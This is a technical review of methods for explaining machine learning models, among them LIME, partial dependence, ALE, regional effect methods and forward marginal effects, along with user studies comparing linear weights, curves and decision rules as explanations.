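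A straight line can be enough to explain a model over a narrow range of inputs. In *AutoLIME and PWA-LIME*, Porcari, Breschi and Formentin (2025) explained a neural network that predicts the motion of an unbalanced disk, which behaves like a pendulum. The effect of gravity on the disk depends on the sine of its angle. In one test, they drew angles around π with a standard deviation of 0.5 radians. A straight line accounts for 99% of the variation of the sine over such a sample, and they describe the region as almost linear. For a wider range of angles, they propose dividing the points into clusters, fitting a linear model to each, and explaining the centre of each cluster. The user has to choose the number of clusters, and the researchers call their results preliminary.

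A linear explanation can fit one prediction of a model well and another poorly. *On the Art and Science of Machine Learning Explanations* (2018) applied LIME to a gradient boosting model, which adds up many small decision trees. The training data included an attribute that was pure noise. For a case with a low prediction, the local R² was adequate and the weights looked reasonable. For a case with a high prediction, the fit was poor and the noise attribute had the largest contribution. An analyst could therefore check the fit for each case and add a non-linear term only where the linear fit is poor.

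### The same case explained twice

All but a few variants of these methods draw random points, so two runs on the same case can give different explanations. *Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) defines an explanation method as stable when repeated runs under the same conditions give statistically equal results.

*S-LIME* (2021) shows how inconsistent LIME can be. The black-box model was a random forest of 500 trees trained on breast cancer data. The researchers ran LIME 100 times on one randomly chosen case, with 1,000 fresh points and five selected attributes each time. Only three attributes appeared consistently, and the others varied considerably from run to run. More points would help, but according to the paper it is difficult to know in advance how many more. They also take time, because the black-box model has to process each one. *BayLIME* (2020) finds that reducing the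 number of queries to save time makes the inconsistency worse.

The neural-tree experiments seem to contradict this, since LIME's stability there is at least 0.98 on every dataset, including breast cancer. The models and settings differ, but the measure also matters. The score is the average cosine similarity between the weights from different runs, which depends mostly on the largest weights. Suppose one run gives five attributes the weights 10, 8, 6, 1 and 0, and another gives them 10, 8, 6, 0 and 1. The similarity is 0.995, although the runs disagree about which attribute comes fourth and which has no effect. *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) describes two indices that avoid this problem, one for whether repeated runs select the same attributes and one for whether the runs give those attributes the same weights.

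On the cosine measure, the neural tree was less stable than the linear model on all eight datasets. The difference was negligible for diabetes and wine but large for digits, where the tree scored 0.82 and the linear model 0.98. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* suggests that more variation can increase the chance of finding the most faithful explanation. That would help an analyst who runs the method many times and keeps the best fit, but not a loan applicant who receives only one explanation.

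Shrestha and colleagues also describe the MARS explanations as more stable, but they measured stability by the standard deviation of the RMSE across different cases. This shows that the surrogate is about equally faithful for most cases, but it doesn't show whether a second run would find the same hinges.

Fitting the surrogate to real training cases instead of random points removes the randomness, but *OptiLIME* (2020) warns that such a surrogate may approximate the model badly where training cases are few. The neural-tree experiments support this warning with results for DLIME, a method that fits a line to the cluster of training cases nearest to the one it explains. DLIME's explanations are perfectly stable, scoring 1.000 on every dataset, but they fit the model slightly worse than ordinary LIME's, with an average R² of 0.48 against 0.51.

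Even unlimited sampling would not make neighbouring explanations vary smoothly, because LIME's default version for tables first sorts each attribute's values into bins. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, calculated the weights' limit as the number of sampled points grows. In that limit, cases in the same bins get the same explanation, and the explanation can change abruptly at the edge of a bin. Two houses that differ by one square foot could therefore have noticeably different explanations, although the model's curve barely changes between them.

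### Faithful outputs, misleading weights

A surrogate can agree with the model's predictions and still mislead. Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2018) tested this in *The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* with networks that recognise handwritten digits and judge film reviews. The networks received the original images and texts, while LIME explained their predictions using a separate set of simpler attributes, such as coarse pixels or word counts. The researchers then added random noise to the simpler attributes only.

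LIME's surrogates reproduced the networks' predictions almost perfectly, even when the attributes were very noisy or the researchers had deleted a random selection of them. The weights in such an explanation describe noise, but the score for reproducing predictions stays high. The researchers also built networks that must use their own linear explanation to make the prediction. These networks became less accurate as the noise increased, which made the problem visible. The experiment used images and text, so it does not show how often this happens with tables, where the model and the explanation normally use the same attributes.

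*Regional Explanations* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that, even on tabular data, LIME can assign importance to attributes that neither affect the model's output nor are statistically related to attributes that do. It proposes dividing the inputs into regions where the same attributes matter and computing importance within each region.

Some published scores hardly test the explanation. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework*, report a fidelity of 0.998 for SHAP explanations of a network that predicts the energy use of buildings. This score measures only whether the contributions add up to the prediction. SHAP's completeness guarantees that they do, apart from approximation errors, so a high score is not evidence that the explanation captures trends. When the researchers changed the inputs slightly, the same explanations had a stability of only 0.72. They add that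 LIME's linear fit works well for their other task, detecting faults in power lines, but not for energy use, which depends on the type of building in a very non-linear way.

A more direct test is to explain a model whose workings are already known. Lahiri and Edakunni trained shallow decision trees, treated the attributes on a case's path as the correct ones, and counted how many of them appeared in the top half of each explanation's ranking. LIME's linear explanation and the linear model tree scored almost the same on breast cancer (72% and 75%) and heart disease (81% and 82%). On the Pima diabetes data, LIME found 98% of the correct attributes and the linear model tree found 82%, although the linear model tree had matched a random forest's outputs more closely on the same dataset.

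## Computational experiments on summaries of a whole model

There are several ways to draw a single curve showing how a model's predictions depend on living area across all houses, not just near one house. The main methods agree if the model adds up a separate effect for each attribute. When attributes interact, the methods can differ, and any single curve can be wrong for most of the cases it summarises.

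### Three ways to draw a curve

The oldest method is partial dependence. An analyst sets the living area of every house in the data to the same value z, leaves the other attributes alone, and averages the model's outputs:

PD(z) = (1/n) Σ f(z, other attributes of house i)

Repeating this for many values of z gives the curve. Without the averaging, each house has its own curve, which shows how the model's prediction for that house would change if only its living area changed. Statisticians call these individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves.

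Partial dependence can use predictions for houses that don't exist. If one house in the data has five bathrooms, the method also computes the model's predicted price for a 1,000-square-foot house with five bathrooms. The model was not trained on any such house, so this prediction may be arbitrary. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (Palar, Saves and colleagues, 2026) lists highly correlated inputs among the conditions in engineering that standard explanation methods handle poorly.

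Accumulated local effects, or ALE, reduce this problem by making only small changes. The analyst divides the range of living area into intervals and moves each house only from the lower edge of its own interval to the upper edge. The curve is the running total of the average changes:

ALE(z) = Σ over intervals up to z of the average of [f(upper edge, others) − f(lower edge, others)]

For the model f(x) = 100 + 25x², four intervals of 1,000 square feet give changes of $25k, $75k, $125k and $175k. The running totals of $25k, $100k, $225k and $400k equal the total increase in the model's price by the end of each interval.

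The third method, distillation, fits an additive curve explanation to the model's outputs by minimising the squared difference between the two.

### Five datasets and five summaries

Tan, Caruana and colleagues measured how faithful summaries of a whole model are in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation* (2018). They trained neural networks with two hidden layers of 512 units on five datasets. They then fitted two additive explanations to each network's outputs, one made of boosted trees and the other of smooth curves called splines.

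They compared these with partial dependence and with two summaries built from local explanations. One averaged the SHAP scores of all cases that share a value of the attribute. The other did the same with the network's gradient multiplied by the attribute's value.

| Summary | Bike rentals | Loan scores | Telescope signals | Pneumonia | FICO credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted curves (trees) | 0.92 | 1.74 | 1.78 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
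| Fitted curves (splines) | 0.92 | 1.71 | 1.75 | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| Partial dependence | 0.94 | 3.85 | 3.17 | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Averaged SHAP | 0.96 | 4.83 | 2.15 | 0.46 | 0.16 |
| Averaged gradients | 1.20 | 5.93 | 2.93 | 0.43 | 0.16 |

*Root mean squared error against the network's output. Each column has its own units.*

On the loan data, the least faithful summary had more than three times the error of the best. The network's error in predicting the true loan scores was 1.91, and partial dependence differed from the network by twice that amount. On the FICO credit data, all five summaries had nearly the same error. Tan and colleagues note that many attributes in this data have almost straight curves, and almost any method can recover a sum of nearly straight lines.

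How much the choice of summary matters depends on the model's complexity as well as the data. Repeating the loan comparison with a network of only eight hidden units gave errors of 1.15 for the fitted curves, 1.28 for averaged SHAP and 1.54 for averaged gradients. The choice made little difference for this simple network but a large one for the more accurate network.

A few extreme values can also make averaged gradients very inaccurate. For the small network on the telescope data, 99% of the rates of change were between −5.6 and 6, but 16 were larger than 1,000 in absolute value. The averaged gradients had an error of 35.4, compared with 1.1 for the fitted curves.

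The fitted curves have a built-in advantage because they minimise the same squared gap that the table reports. Partial dependence measures how the output changes on average when one attribute changes alone, and its formula doesn't require the curves to add up to the network's output. The study included no summary made of straight lines, so it doesn't show how much faithfulness a linear trend would have lost.

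A curve for the whole model can still reveal problems that explanations of single predictions would miss. FICO had encouraged modellers to make the prediction only rise or only fall with each of 16 attributes. The network's output moved in the expected direction for 15, but all the methods showed it rising with the number of months since the applicant's most recent account opened, when it should have fallen. When Tan and colleagues varied that attribute directly, the prediction rose for 70% of the applicants, so the curve's direction was not a reliable guide for the other 30%.

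### When no single curve works

In the bike column, three of the methods have almost the same error, but even the smallest, 0.92, is more than twice the network's own error of 0.38 against the true rentals. The cause is an interaction between the time of day and the type of day. Demand peaks in the morning and evening rush hours on working days, but around midday on weekends. A single curve for the time of day has to average the two patterns, however well it is fitted. Adding terms for pairs of attributes reduced the explanation's error against the true rentals from 0.98 to 0.60.

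Averaging can hide a lot, as an invented model of flat prices shows. In this model, every fifth-floor flat costs $300,000. Each floor up adds $10,000 in a building with a lift and subtracts $10,000 in a building without one. There are nine floors, and half the flats on each floor are in buildings with a lift. If x₁ is the number of floors above the fifth, the price is $300,000 + $10,000x₁ with a lift and $300,000 − $10,000x₁ without one.

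The average trend has a slope of zero, which is wrong for every flat, and its predicted price is wrong by up to $40,000. A curve would do no better than a line, because the model's response for each flat is a straight line. Even if the analyst adds a separate adjustment for the lift, the best additive explanation is a constant $300,000, with an R² of 0. Splitting the flats by whether they have a lift gives two lines that match the model exactly.

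Tan and colleagues found the same effect in a test with a known formula. When the formula was a sum of separate curves, the fitted explanations differed from the large network by only 0.07 to 0.08. Adding three interactions raised this error to 0.35. One interaction was x₁x₂, with x₁ spread evenly around zero. The fitted curve for x₂ did not change, although the effect of x₂ now depended on x₁.

One response is to report the interaction as a number of its own. *Woodelf++* (2026), an algorithm for collections of decision trees, uses a definition based on partial dependence. For two attributes it is

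interaction = PD of both − PD of the first − PD of the second + average output

For a seventh-floor flat with a lift, the interaction is 320 − 300 − 300 + 300 = 20, which accounts for the flat's entire $20,000 difference from the average. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) proposes a classification that detects when an attribute's effect reverses direction in a single prediction. The user does not need to know which other attribute is responsible.

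Another approach separates the readable part of the model from the rest. In *An interpretable neural network model through piecewise linear approximation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained a piecewise linear curve for each attribute together with a network that captures interactions. With one segment per attribute, the readable part is a set of linear trends. More segments allow non-linear trends, but the reader still doesn't see what the network contributes.

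### Searching for the right split

Regional effect methods look for attributes that play the role of the lift. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, describe a search that works as follows:

1. Draw an ICE curve for every case and shift each curve so that it averages zero. This removes differences in level, such as one flat being dearer than another on every floor.
2. Try every possible split on the other attributes. For each one, add up the squared distances between the individual curves and the average curve on their side of the split.
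3. Keep the split with the smallest total and repeat the search on each side.

The squared distances measure heterogeneity, which is how much the individual curves differ in shape. In the flat-price example, one split on the lift reduces heterogeneity to zero. In the house-price example, living area is the only attribute, so all the curves are identical and the method would never split, even though the curve bends. Regional methods of this kind remove interactions, but each region may still need a curve rather than a line.

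In one test of REPID, the slope of an attribute was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two other attributes. The average slope was 4, which no case had. The researchers trained a random forest on 500 cases and applied REPID to it. The first split removed 83.5% of the heterogeneity, and a second level of splits brought the total to 97.5%.

The results were less clear on real data. For a random forest trained on data from 891 Titanic passengers, average predicted survival fell with age until 20 and then levelled off. The splits, mainly on sex, class and fare, separated groups with very different trends. For men in the middle and lower classes, predicted survival dropped steeply from childhood until an age between 20 and 30. For women in the upper and middle classes or with expensive tickets, it stayed high at every age. The splits removed 64% of the heterogeneity, so passengers within the same region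 still differed considerably.

REPID relies on partial dependence and has to find new regions for each attribute. The later method GADGET can find one set of regions for several attributes and also works with ALE and SHAP. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) tested GADGET on a formula much like the flat prices: 3x₁ if x₃ is positive and −3x₁ otherwise, plus x₃ in both cases. A neural network learned this from 500 cases, and its partial dependence curve for x₁ was nearly flat. GADGET split the data at x₃ = −0.003, almost exactly at the formula's switch at 0, and removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity for x₁.

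The researchers then made x₁ equal to x₃ plus a little noise. Partial dependence now relied on combinations absent from the network's training data, such as a low x₁ with a high x₃, while ALE mostly avoided them.

A calculation from the formula shows that the two curves also have different shapes in this case. Partial dependence is still flat, but the ALE curve is close to a V, with a slope of about 2.9 at x₁ = 0.5, because nearly all cases there have a positive x₃. The V gives the right rate of change for almost every real case, but it would mislead someone who raised x₁ from −0.5 to 0.5 while x₃ stayed negative. The V shows no net change in the output, whereas the formula gives a fall of 3. With ALE, GADGET found the right attribute to split on and approximately the right threshold, whether or not the attributes were correlated.

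### How much the splits explain

In *Effector*, Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues (2024) present software that reports how much of the variance in a model's output the software's curves reproduce. They applied it to a neural network that predicts hourly bike rentals. One curve per attribute reproduced 70.3% of the variance. Splitting the curve for hour added 18.7 percentage points, and splitting the one for temperature added another 1.1, for a total of 90.2% (the figures are rounded).

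The software rejected splits for two other attributes as redundant, which keeps the explanation short. Splitting the curve for working days would have added 5.5 points on its own, but it captures the same interaction as the split for the hour. Once the hour had separate curves, the extra split made the fit worse. In July 2026, Gkolemis and colleagues compared nine other packages for drawing such curves, and none reported the share of variance explained.

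Their claim that a user who studies the curves and accepted splits understands 90.2% of the model's behaviour is too strong, because the figure covers only outputs, not rates of change. The curves for the hour also still hide large differences between individual curves. A typical individual curve differed from the average by 96 rentals before the split, and by 55 after the split into four regions defined by working day, temperature and year.

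*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), by the same group of researchers, builds a predictive model out of regional curves. Each attribute gets its own regions. If all attributes shared the same regions, humidity would have separate curves for working days and days off only because the hour needs them, even though humidity interacts with nothing. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that such a model's error in copying a black box is at most the number of attributes times the sum of their squared heterogeneities, so reducing heterogeneity lowers this bound.

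Separate regions can make a trend harder to read. In the bike model, temperature has one curve for the day and another for the night. If the hour moves from night to day, the prediction follows the hour's curve but also jumps from one temperature curve to the other, and the hour's curve doesn't include that jump. The paper marks such places with a dotted line and an arrow showing the jump's direction, but a reader who overlooks the mark will misjudge the change.

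Regional methods may also help to explain why explanation methods disagree. *GRANITE* (2026) shows that, when attributes are independent, scores that include interactions differ from scores that leave them out only by interaction effects, so the two agree in regions where interactions are weak. However, *Beyond Global Importance* (2026) found that its index of heterogeneity could change considerably with the number of regions, especially when there were only two or three.

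### The effect of a stated change

Instead of drawing a curve, an analyst can report what a specific change does. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, define the forward marginal effect of increasing an attribute by h as

effect = f(x + h, other attributes) − f(x, other attributes)

Economists more often report the rate of change at x and read it as the effect of one extra unit. Scholbeck and colleagues advise against this for non-linear models. For the 2,000-square-foot house, the rate is $50k per thousand square feet, but adding a thousand square feet raises the predicted price by $75k. This second figure, the forward effect, is always exact for the model. Unlike LIME's weights, it involves no random sampling, and the user chooses only the attribute and the size of the change.

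The effect alone doesn't show what happens on the way. Someone told that 1,000 square feet add $75k may assume that 500 would add half as much. Scholbeck and colleagues therefore add a non-linearity measure, which compares the model with the straight line between the start and the end of the change:

NLM = 1 − ∫ (f − straight line)² / ∫ (f − average of f)²

Both integrals run along the path from x to x + h. Despite its name, the measure equals 1 when the model is linear along the path and falls as the model becomes less linear. When the measure is negative, the average output describes the model along the path better than the line does.

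For f(x) = 100 + 25x², the integrals simplify to

NLM = 1 − 3h² / (30x² + 30xh + 8h²)

| Change in living area (sq ft) | Model's change in price ($k) | Change predicted from the starting rate ($k) | NLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 2,500 | 31.3 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 2,000 to 3,000 | 75 | 50 | 0.96 |
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 200 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 2,000 to 5,000 | 375 | 150 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 to 5,000 | 400 | 0 | 0.63 |

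The measure is most useful when the output changes direction. For the earlier model x(4 − x), increasing x from 1 to 3 has an effect of zero, because the output rises from 3 to 4 and then falls back to 3. The NLM is −5, which clearly shows that "no effect" is a poor summary.

The NLM is less sensitive to a steady bend. Scholbeck and colleagues suggest that an analyst could look for the largest change that is still approximately linear, for example with an NLM of at least 0.9. Starting from the 2,000-square-foot house, this threshold allows an extension of about 2,000 square feet, over which the model's rate triples from $50k to $150k per 1,000 square feet. Half of that extension adds $75k, but a reader who assumes proportionality would expect $100k. A high NLM therefore doesn't guarantee a constant rate. A simple extra check is to compute the effect of a smaller change as well.

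The start and end points also have to be realistic. In one demonstration, a random forest learned a quadratic curve from values between −5 and 5. The effects of a one-unit increase became erratic for starting values above 4, because the end points were outside the training data.

### Averages within regions

Averaging forward effects over a whole dataset brings back the problem from the flat-price example, where the average effect of moving up one floor is zero. Scholbeck and colleagues instead grow a decision tree that groups cases with similar effects, and report the average effect and average NLM in each group. Unlike the basic regional methods, the tree can split on the attribute of interest itself, so it can handle bends as well as interactions.

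House prices in Boston illustrate this. One extra room per dwelling raised the predicted median price of a district by $5,430 on average, with a standard deviation equal to 68% of that average. In a group of 113 districts, defined partly by the number of rooms, the average was $6,790 and the standard deviation was only 31% of it. The average NLM in the group was 0.93, but its standard deviation was about 0.33, so a straight line must describe some of these districts poorly.

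Splitting the data into groups does not make the effects more uniform in every group. In another example, the researchers lowered the crime rate by five points, and the effects had a relative spread of 32% overall. Two of the three groups had spreads of 6% or less, but the spread was 65% in the group with the highest crime rates. The average effect in that group was $860, with a 95% confidence interval from $650 to $1,070. The interval describes uncertainty about the average, so the effect for a single district could easily fall outside it.

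The R package *fmeffects* (2023) was the first software for forward effects and the non-linearity measure. More recent work on marginal effects comes mainly from statistics. *FormulaCompiler.jl and Margins.jl* (2026) describes tools for computing these effects in the programming language Julia. Its planned extensions include models of survival times, and it suggests that differences in effects across the data could identify groups for whom an intervention works differently.

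*A Practical Guide to Estimating Conditional Marginal Effects* (2025) offers an alternative to splitting. It averages the rate of change among cases with the same value of a second attribute, then tracks how that average varies with the attribute. This avoids choosing an arbitrary threshold when an interaction changes gradually, such as when a bathroom adds more value the larger the house. The guide covers effects on real outcomes, which require assumptions about cause and effect, but an analyst who only wants to describe a model can compute the same averages from its outputs without those assumptions.

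## User studies of linear weights, curves and unfaithful explanations

Calculations can show how far a straight line departs from a model, but not whether people find the line easier to use. Experiments suggest that ease of use depends on the task. In one detailed comparison, people read linear weights faster and remembered them better than curves, but answered "what if" questions more accurately with the curves.

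### Effort counted in turning points

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, made that comparison after designing a hybrid explanation that mixes curves with linear weights. To control the mix, they needed a measure of reading effort. Earlier research on charts had found that people take longer to understand a line graph when its trend changes, especially when it reverses. They therefore cut each curve at its turning points and call the sections visual chunks:

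chunks in a curve = number of turning points + 1

A curve that rises, falls and rises again has two turning points and so three chunks. A linear trend appears either as a straight-line graph or as a bar in a lollipop chart, where a dot at the end of a thin bar marks the weight. The total effort is then

load = chunks in all curves + α × number of straight-line graphs + β × number of bars

An attribute that the explanation leaves out adds nothing.

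To estimate α and β, the researchers timed 305 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as each studied one of 27 explanations of Boston house prices. The explanations had 4, 8 or 12 attributes, with none, some or all of them drawn as curves. Participants knew they would have to answer questions from memory, so the time measures the effort of learning an explanation and not just of looking at it. They estimated α = 1.83 and β = 0.686, which means that a straight-line graph takes as much effort as 1.83 chunks of a curve, and a bar as much as 0.686 chunks. The regression used to estimate these weights had an R² of 0.34, so most of the variation in reading time had other causes.

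The regression itself gives reasons for caution. It originally had separate terms for the number of curves and the number of chunks:

log(time) = 0.385 × curves − 0.073 × chunks + 0.071 × straight-line graphs + 0.049 × bars + other terms

The minus sign means that, for a given number of curves, people spent less time when the curves had more chunks, whereas the measure is based on the opposite assumption. Abdul and colleagues suggest that people process several chunks at once. Since the curves in the study had about 3.4 chunks each, the researchers merged the first two terms into one term of 0.039 per chunk. An average curve then adds about 0.13 to the logarithm of the time, nearly twice as much as a straight-line graph and nearly three times as much as a bar. The timings are consistent with a curve taking more effort than a line, but they don't show that turning points are the reason.

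The merged formula also gives the wrong result for simple curves. The house-price curve f(x) = 100 + 25x² is flat at the very start of its range but never turns after that, so it has one chunk and counts as easier than a straight-line graph. In the original regression, a curve with one chunk adds 0.31, while a straight-line graph adds only 0.07.

The published weight for a bar, 0.686, also looks wrong. The weight for a straight-line graph, 1.83, is its coefficient divided by 0.039. The same calculation gives 1.23 for a bar, while 0.686 is close to the ratio of the bar's coefficient to the straight-line graph's. Bars still take less time than straight-line graphs, but twelve bars would have a load of about 15 instead of 8. This matters because the researchers used the calibrated load to choose the hybrid for their main study.

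### Deciding which attributes keep their curves

The method builds many models that differ in how many attributes they leave out and how many they treat as linear:

1. Rank the attributes by how much information each gives about the outcome, and drop the least informative ones.
2. Among the rest, give a linear weight to those whose relationship with the outcome is closest to a straight line.
3. Fit curves for the others, adding a penalty of λ∫f″(t)²dt for each curve f. A larger λ gives smoother curves.

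With 12 attributes, there are 531,441 ways to decide which ones to drop, straighten or leave curved. Because the rankings fix the order, the search considers at most 91 combinations. As it drops or straightens more attributes, the remaining curves tend to wiggle more to make up for the lost accuracy, so the method gradually raises the minimum λ.

These models predict the outcome themselves instead of copying a black-box model, so simplifying them reduces predictive accuracy, not faithfulness. Abdul and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy on four datasets. On two, including Boston housing, some hybrids were about as accurate as the full set of curves, with about as little load as a linear model. On a third, each gain in accuracy required more load. On the fourth, which covers house prices in Ames, Iowa, a linear model was slightly more accurate than the full set of curves, but some hybrids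 matched the linear model's accuracy with less load because a few curves replaced several weights.

### Quicker to learn, harder to apply

For the main study, the researchers chose a hybrid that favoured their method, with accuracy close to that of the full curves and a load close to that of the linear weights. Each participant saw one of the three explanations of Boston house prices. They studied it, drew the curves and set the weights from memory, and matched unlabelled charts to attributes. They then saw the explanation again and answered questions about how much the price would change if an attribute went from one value to another.

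Abdul and colleagues scored the drawings by converting them back into a model and computing its R² against the explanation the person had seen.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading time | curves slowest; weights and hybrid about equal |
| Recall from memory | curves worst; weights and hybrid about equal |
| Matching charts to attributes | no significant difference |
| Self-reported effort | no significant difference |
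| Error on "what if" questions | weights largest, hybrid in between, curves smallest |

The last row shows how much the choice of task matters. Suppose the owner of the 2,000-square-foot house considers adding 500 square feet. A reader of the linear weight has to multiply $100,000 by a half, while a reader of the curve finds the heights at both sizes, about $125,000 and $156,000, and subtracts. One participant complained that "the multipliers relied on me doing a large portion of the math", and another found negative weights confusing.

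The main study showed all linear trends as bars rather than graphs, so it did not compare straight lines with curves under equal conditions. People can read two heights off a straight-line graph just as they can off a curve, so part of the curves' advantage on "what if" questions may come from the graph format rather than the curvature. Abdul and colleagues recommend line graphs for such questions, but according to their calibration, a straight-line graph takes longer to learn than a bar.

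The ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand are inconclusive because the paper reports them inconsistently. In the statistical test, the weights and the hybrid rated as easier to understand than the curves, but the text describes the weights as surprisingly hard to understand compared with the curves, and later as the least easy of the three. The conclusion that a lower load helps people form more accurate mental models is also only partly supported, because it agrees with the recall scores but conflicts with the "what if" answers.

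The participants were unusually good at reading charts. To qualify, they had to score at least 80% on a chart-reading test, and only 398 of the 1,858 people who attempted the survey did. (The reported group sizes of 130, 131 and 120 add up to 381, not 398.) Abdul and colleagues infer that most lay users would struggle with explanations like these. The advantage of curves on "what if" questions may therefore not extend to the general public.

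### Surrogates of a bike-rental model

In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, another version of their distillation paper, Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) tested surrogates of the neural network that predicts bike rentals. The 50 participants were either doctoral students in science and technology or college-educated people who had taken a machine learning course. Each saw only one explanation.

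| Explanation | Error | Described the daily peaks | Calculated the effect of a change | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curves, 5 attributes | 1.07 | 75% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Tree, 4 levels | 1.16 | 0% | 25% | 17.5 |
| Curves, 2 attributes | 1.14 | 57% | 14% | 7.2 |
| Tree, 2 levels | 1.30 | 0% | 100% | 6.2 |
| Linear equation, 2 attributes | 1.54 | 0% | 83% | 5.2 |
| List of rules | 1.47 | 67% | 0% | 14.9 |

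*Error is the root mean squared error against the true rentals. The last column is the average time for all the questions.*

The linear equation was the quickest to use:

demand = 1 + 0.056 × hour + 0.063 × temperature

Most people who saw the equation calculated the effect of a rise from 15 to 20 degrees correctly, as 5 × 0.063 = 0.315. All of them also described demand as increasing with the hour. That is a correct reading of the equation, which predicts higher demand at 11 p.m. than at 8 a.m. in the same weather, but it misses the morning and evening rush hours. Three quarters of those who saw five curves described both rush-hour peaks.

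The curves also helped people find a mistake in the data, which showed low demand in spring and high demand in winter. A third of the people with five curves noticed it, compared with 8% of those with the larger tree. Ranking the attributes by importance was easier with curves too. 45% of the people with five curves got the whole order right, and nobody with the larger tree did.

Tan and colleagues found the reverse of COGAM's result on "what if" questions. People did well with a linear equation or a small tree and badly with curves. Two differences between the studies probably explain this. Tan and colleagues counted how many people calculated the change precisely, which is difficult from a chart, while Abdul and colleagues measured how far off the answers were. The equation also had only two weights, printed as numbers, and its readers had some technical training. A linear explanation may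 well be easier for calculating an exact figure from a short formula, but a graph can be better for estimating the size of a change.

Each group had only about 6 to 12 people, and Tan and colleagues report no significance tests for the differences. They randomly assigned people only within each of three pairs of explanations, so comparisons across pairs, such as five curves against the linear equation, are even weaker.

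### Weights against rules

A decision tree gives a reader thresholds instead of weights, for example "if alcohol is above 11, go right". In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared the two forms as surrogates of neural networks that classify wines by quality and mushrooms by edibility. Earlier comparisons had produced conflicting results, so they first watched 24 students think aloud.

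Some students with weights multiplied each value by its weight and roughly added the results. Others looked at which values were high or low and remembered only each weight's sign. Students with a tree followed the path from the top. To change a prediction, students with weights often altered the attribute with the largest weight. One divided the necessary change in the total, 290, by the attribute's weight, 90, to find how far to move it. Students with a tree moved an attribute across a threshold at the top or bottom of the path. Some students repeated a change they had made before.

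The main experiment had 340 participants, not counting 300 others who failed the comprehension check. Some participants saw only weights, some saw only trees, and some saw the two in random alternation. They first predicted the network's output in 40 cases, with the explanation visible in some and hidden in others. In another 40 cases, they had to change one attribute to switch the network's prediction.

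| Task | Wine: weights | Wine: tree | Mushrooms: weights | Mushrooms: tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict, explanation visible | – | 74.8% | 65.6% | 78.7% |
| Predict, explanation hidden | 72.3% | 63.9% | – | 63.9% |
| Switch the prediction | 43.6% | 26.8% | no significant difference | no significant difference |

*Percentage correct. A dash marks a score that Rawshan and colleagues report only in a chart.*

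Hiding the tree reduced people's accuracy by 11 to 15 percentage points, while hiding the weights made no significant difference, so people seem to remember weights better than thresholds. Weights worked better for wine, where the relationships were closer to linear, and the tree worked better for mushrooms, where they were less linear. Showing six weights instead of three, or a tree with three levels instead of two, had no significant effect on accuracy, which is further evidence against judging simplicity only by counting terms.

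The explanations agreed with the networks in 90% of the selected cases. Someone who applied an explanation perfectly would have predicted about 90% of the outputs correctly, but even the best result was below 79%. At this level of faithfulness, people's difficulty in applying the explanations reduced accuracy at least as much as the explanations' errors did.

Unfaithfulness probably mattered more when people tried to switch a prediction, because a change that just crosses the surrogate's threshold may not cross the network's. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of how people reason with these explanations, and in its simulations, going further past the threshold raised the success rate. For wine, simulated readers who skipped the arithmetic were more accurate than those who attempted it (73% against 48%), but for mushrooms they were less accurate. The simulations closely matched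 real participants' average scores when the task was to predict outputs.

### Linear weights behind an S-shaped curve

When a model predicts a probability, a linear weight may not give a linear trend. Logistic regression adds the weighted attributes to get a total z, then converts z to a probability with the S-shaped function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which keeps the result between 0 and 1. Each extra unit of an attribute with weight β multiplies the odds by e^β, but the change in probability depends on the starting probability.

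Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of Alice and Bob, who receive the same explanation, a weight of 1.61. Neither could easily work out from this weight how much their risk would change. One extra unit of the feature multiplies each person's odds by five, which raises Alice's risk from 10% to 36% and Bob's from 25% to 62.5%, past the 50% threshold for high risk.

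Their remedy is to replace the S-curve with three straight pieces:

probability = ½ + z/5.2, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1

The middle piece runs from z = −2.6 to z = 2.6. Dervovic and colleagues prove that this function has the smallest squared distance from the S-curve of any function with three linear pieces. The two differ most at the corners, by about 7 percentage points. The function can be applied to any trained logistic regression, or to a GAM with the same S-shaped function, without retraining. Dividing each weight by 5.2 turns it into a change in probability, so 1.61 becomes 31 percentage points per unit.

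| | Logistic: before | Logistic: after | Three pieces: before | Three pieces: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 10% | 36% | 8% | 39% |
| Bob | 25% | 62.5% | 29% | 60% |

(Dervovic and colleagues add the 31 points to the logistic starting risks instead, which gives 41% for Alice and 56% for Bob.)

The single rate does not hold at the flat ends. For a third person with z = −4, a logistic risk of 2%, the three-piece model gives 0% before the extra unit and 4% after it. This change is far smaller than the 31 points implied by the weight. The model gives 0% for all logistic risks below about 7% and 100% for all those above 93%. On loan data from the company Lending Club, about 80% of the predictions of two converted additive models were exactly 0 or 1.

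The researchers measured how much the conversion reduced performance on public credit and bankruptcy datasets. It lowered the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, by at most 0.003 for the three types of model tested. This small drop is weaker evidence than it seems, because replacing a single S-curve leaves the order of cases unchanged, apart from ties at 0 and 1, so the AUC can hardly fall. Calibration, or how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies, is a harder test. The average calibration error rose by about 0.005 and the maximum by about 0.03.

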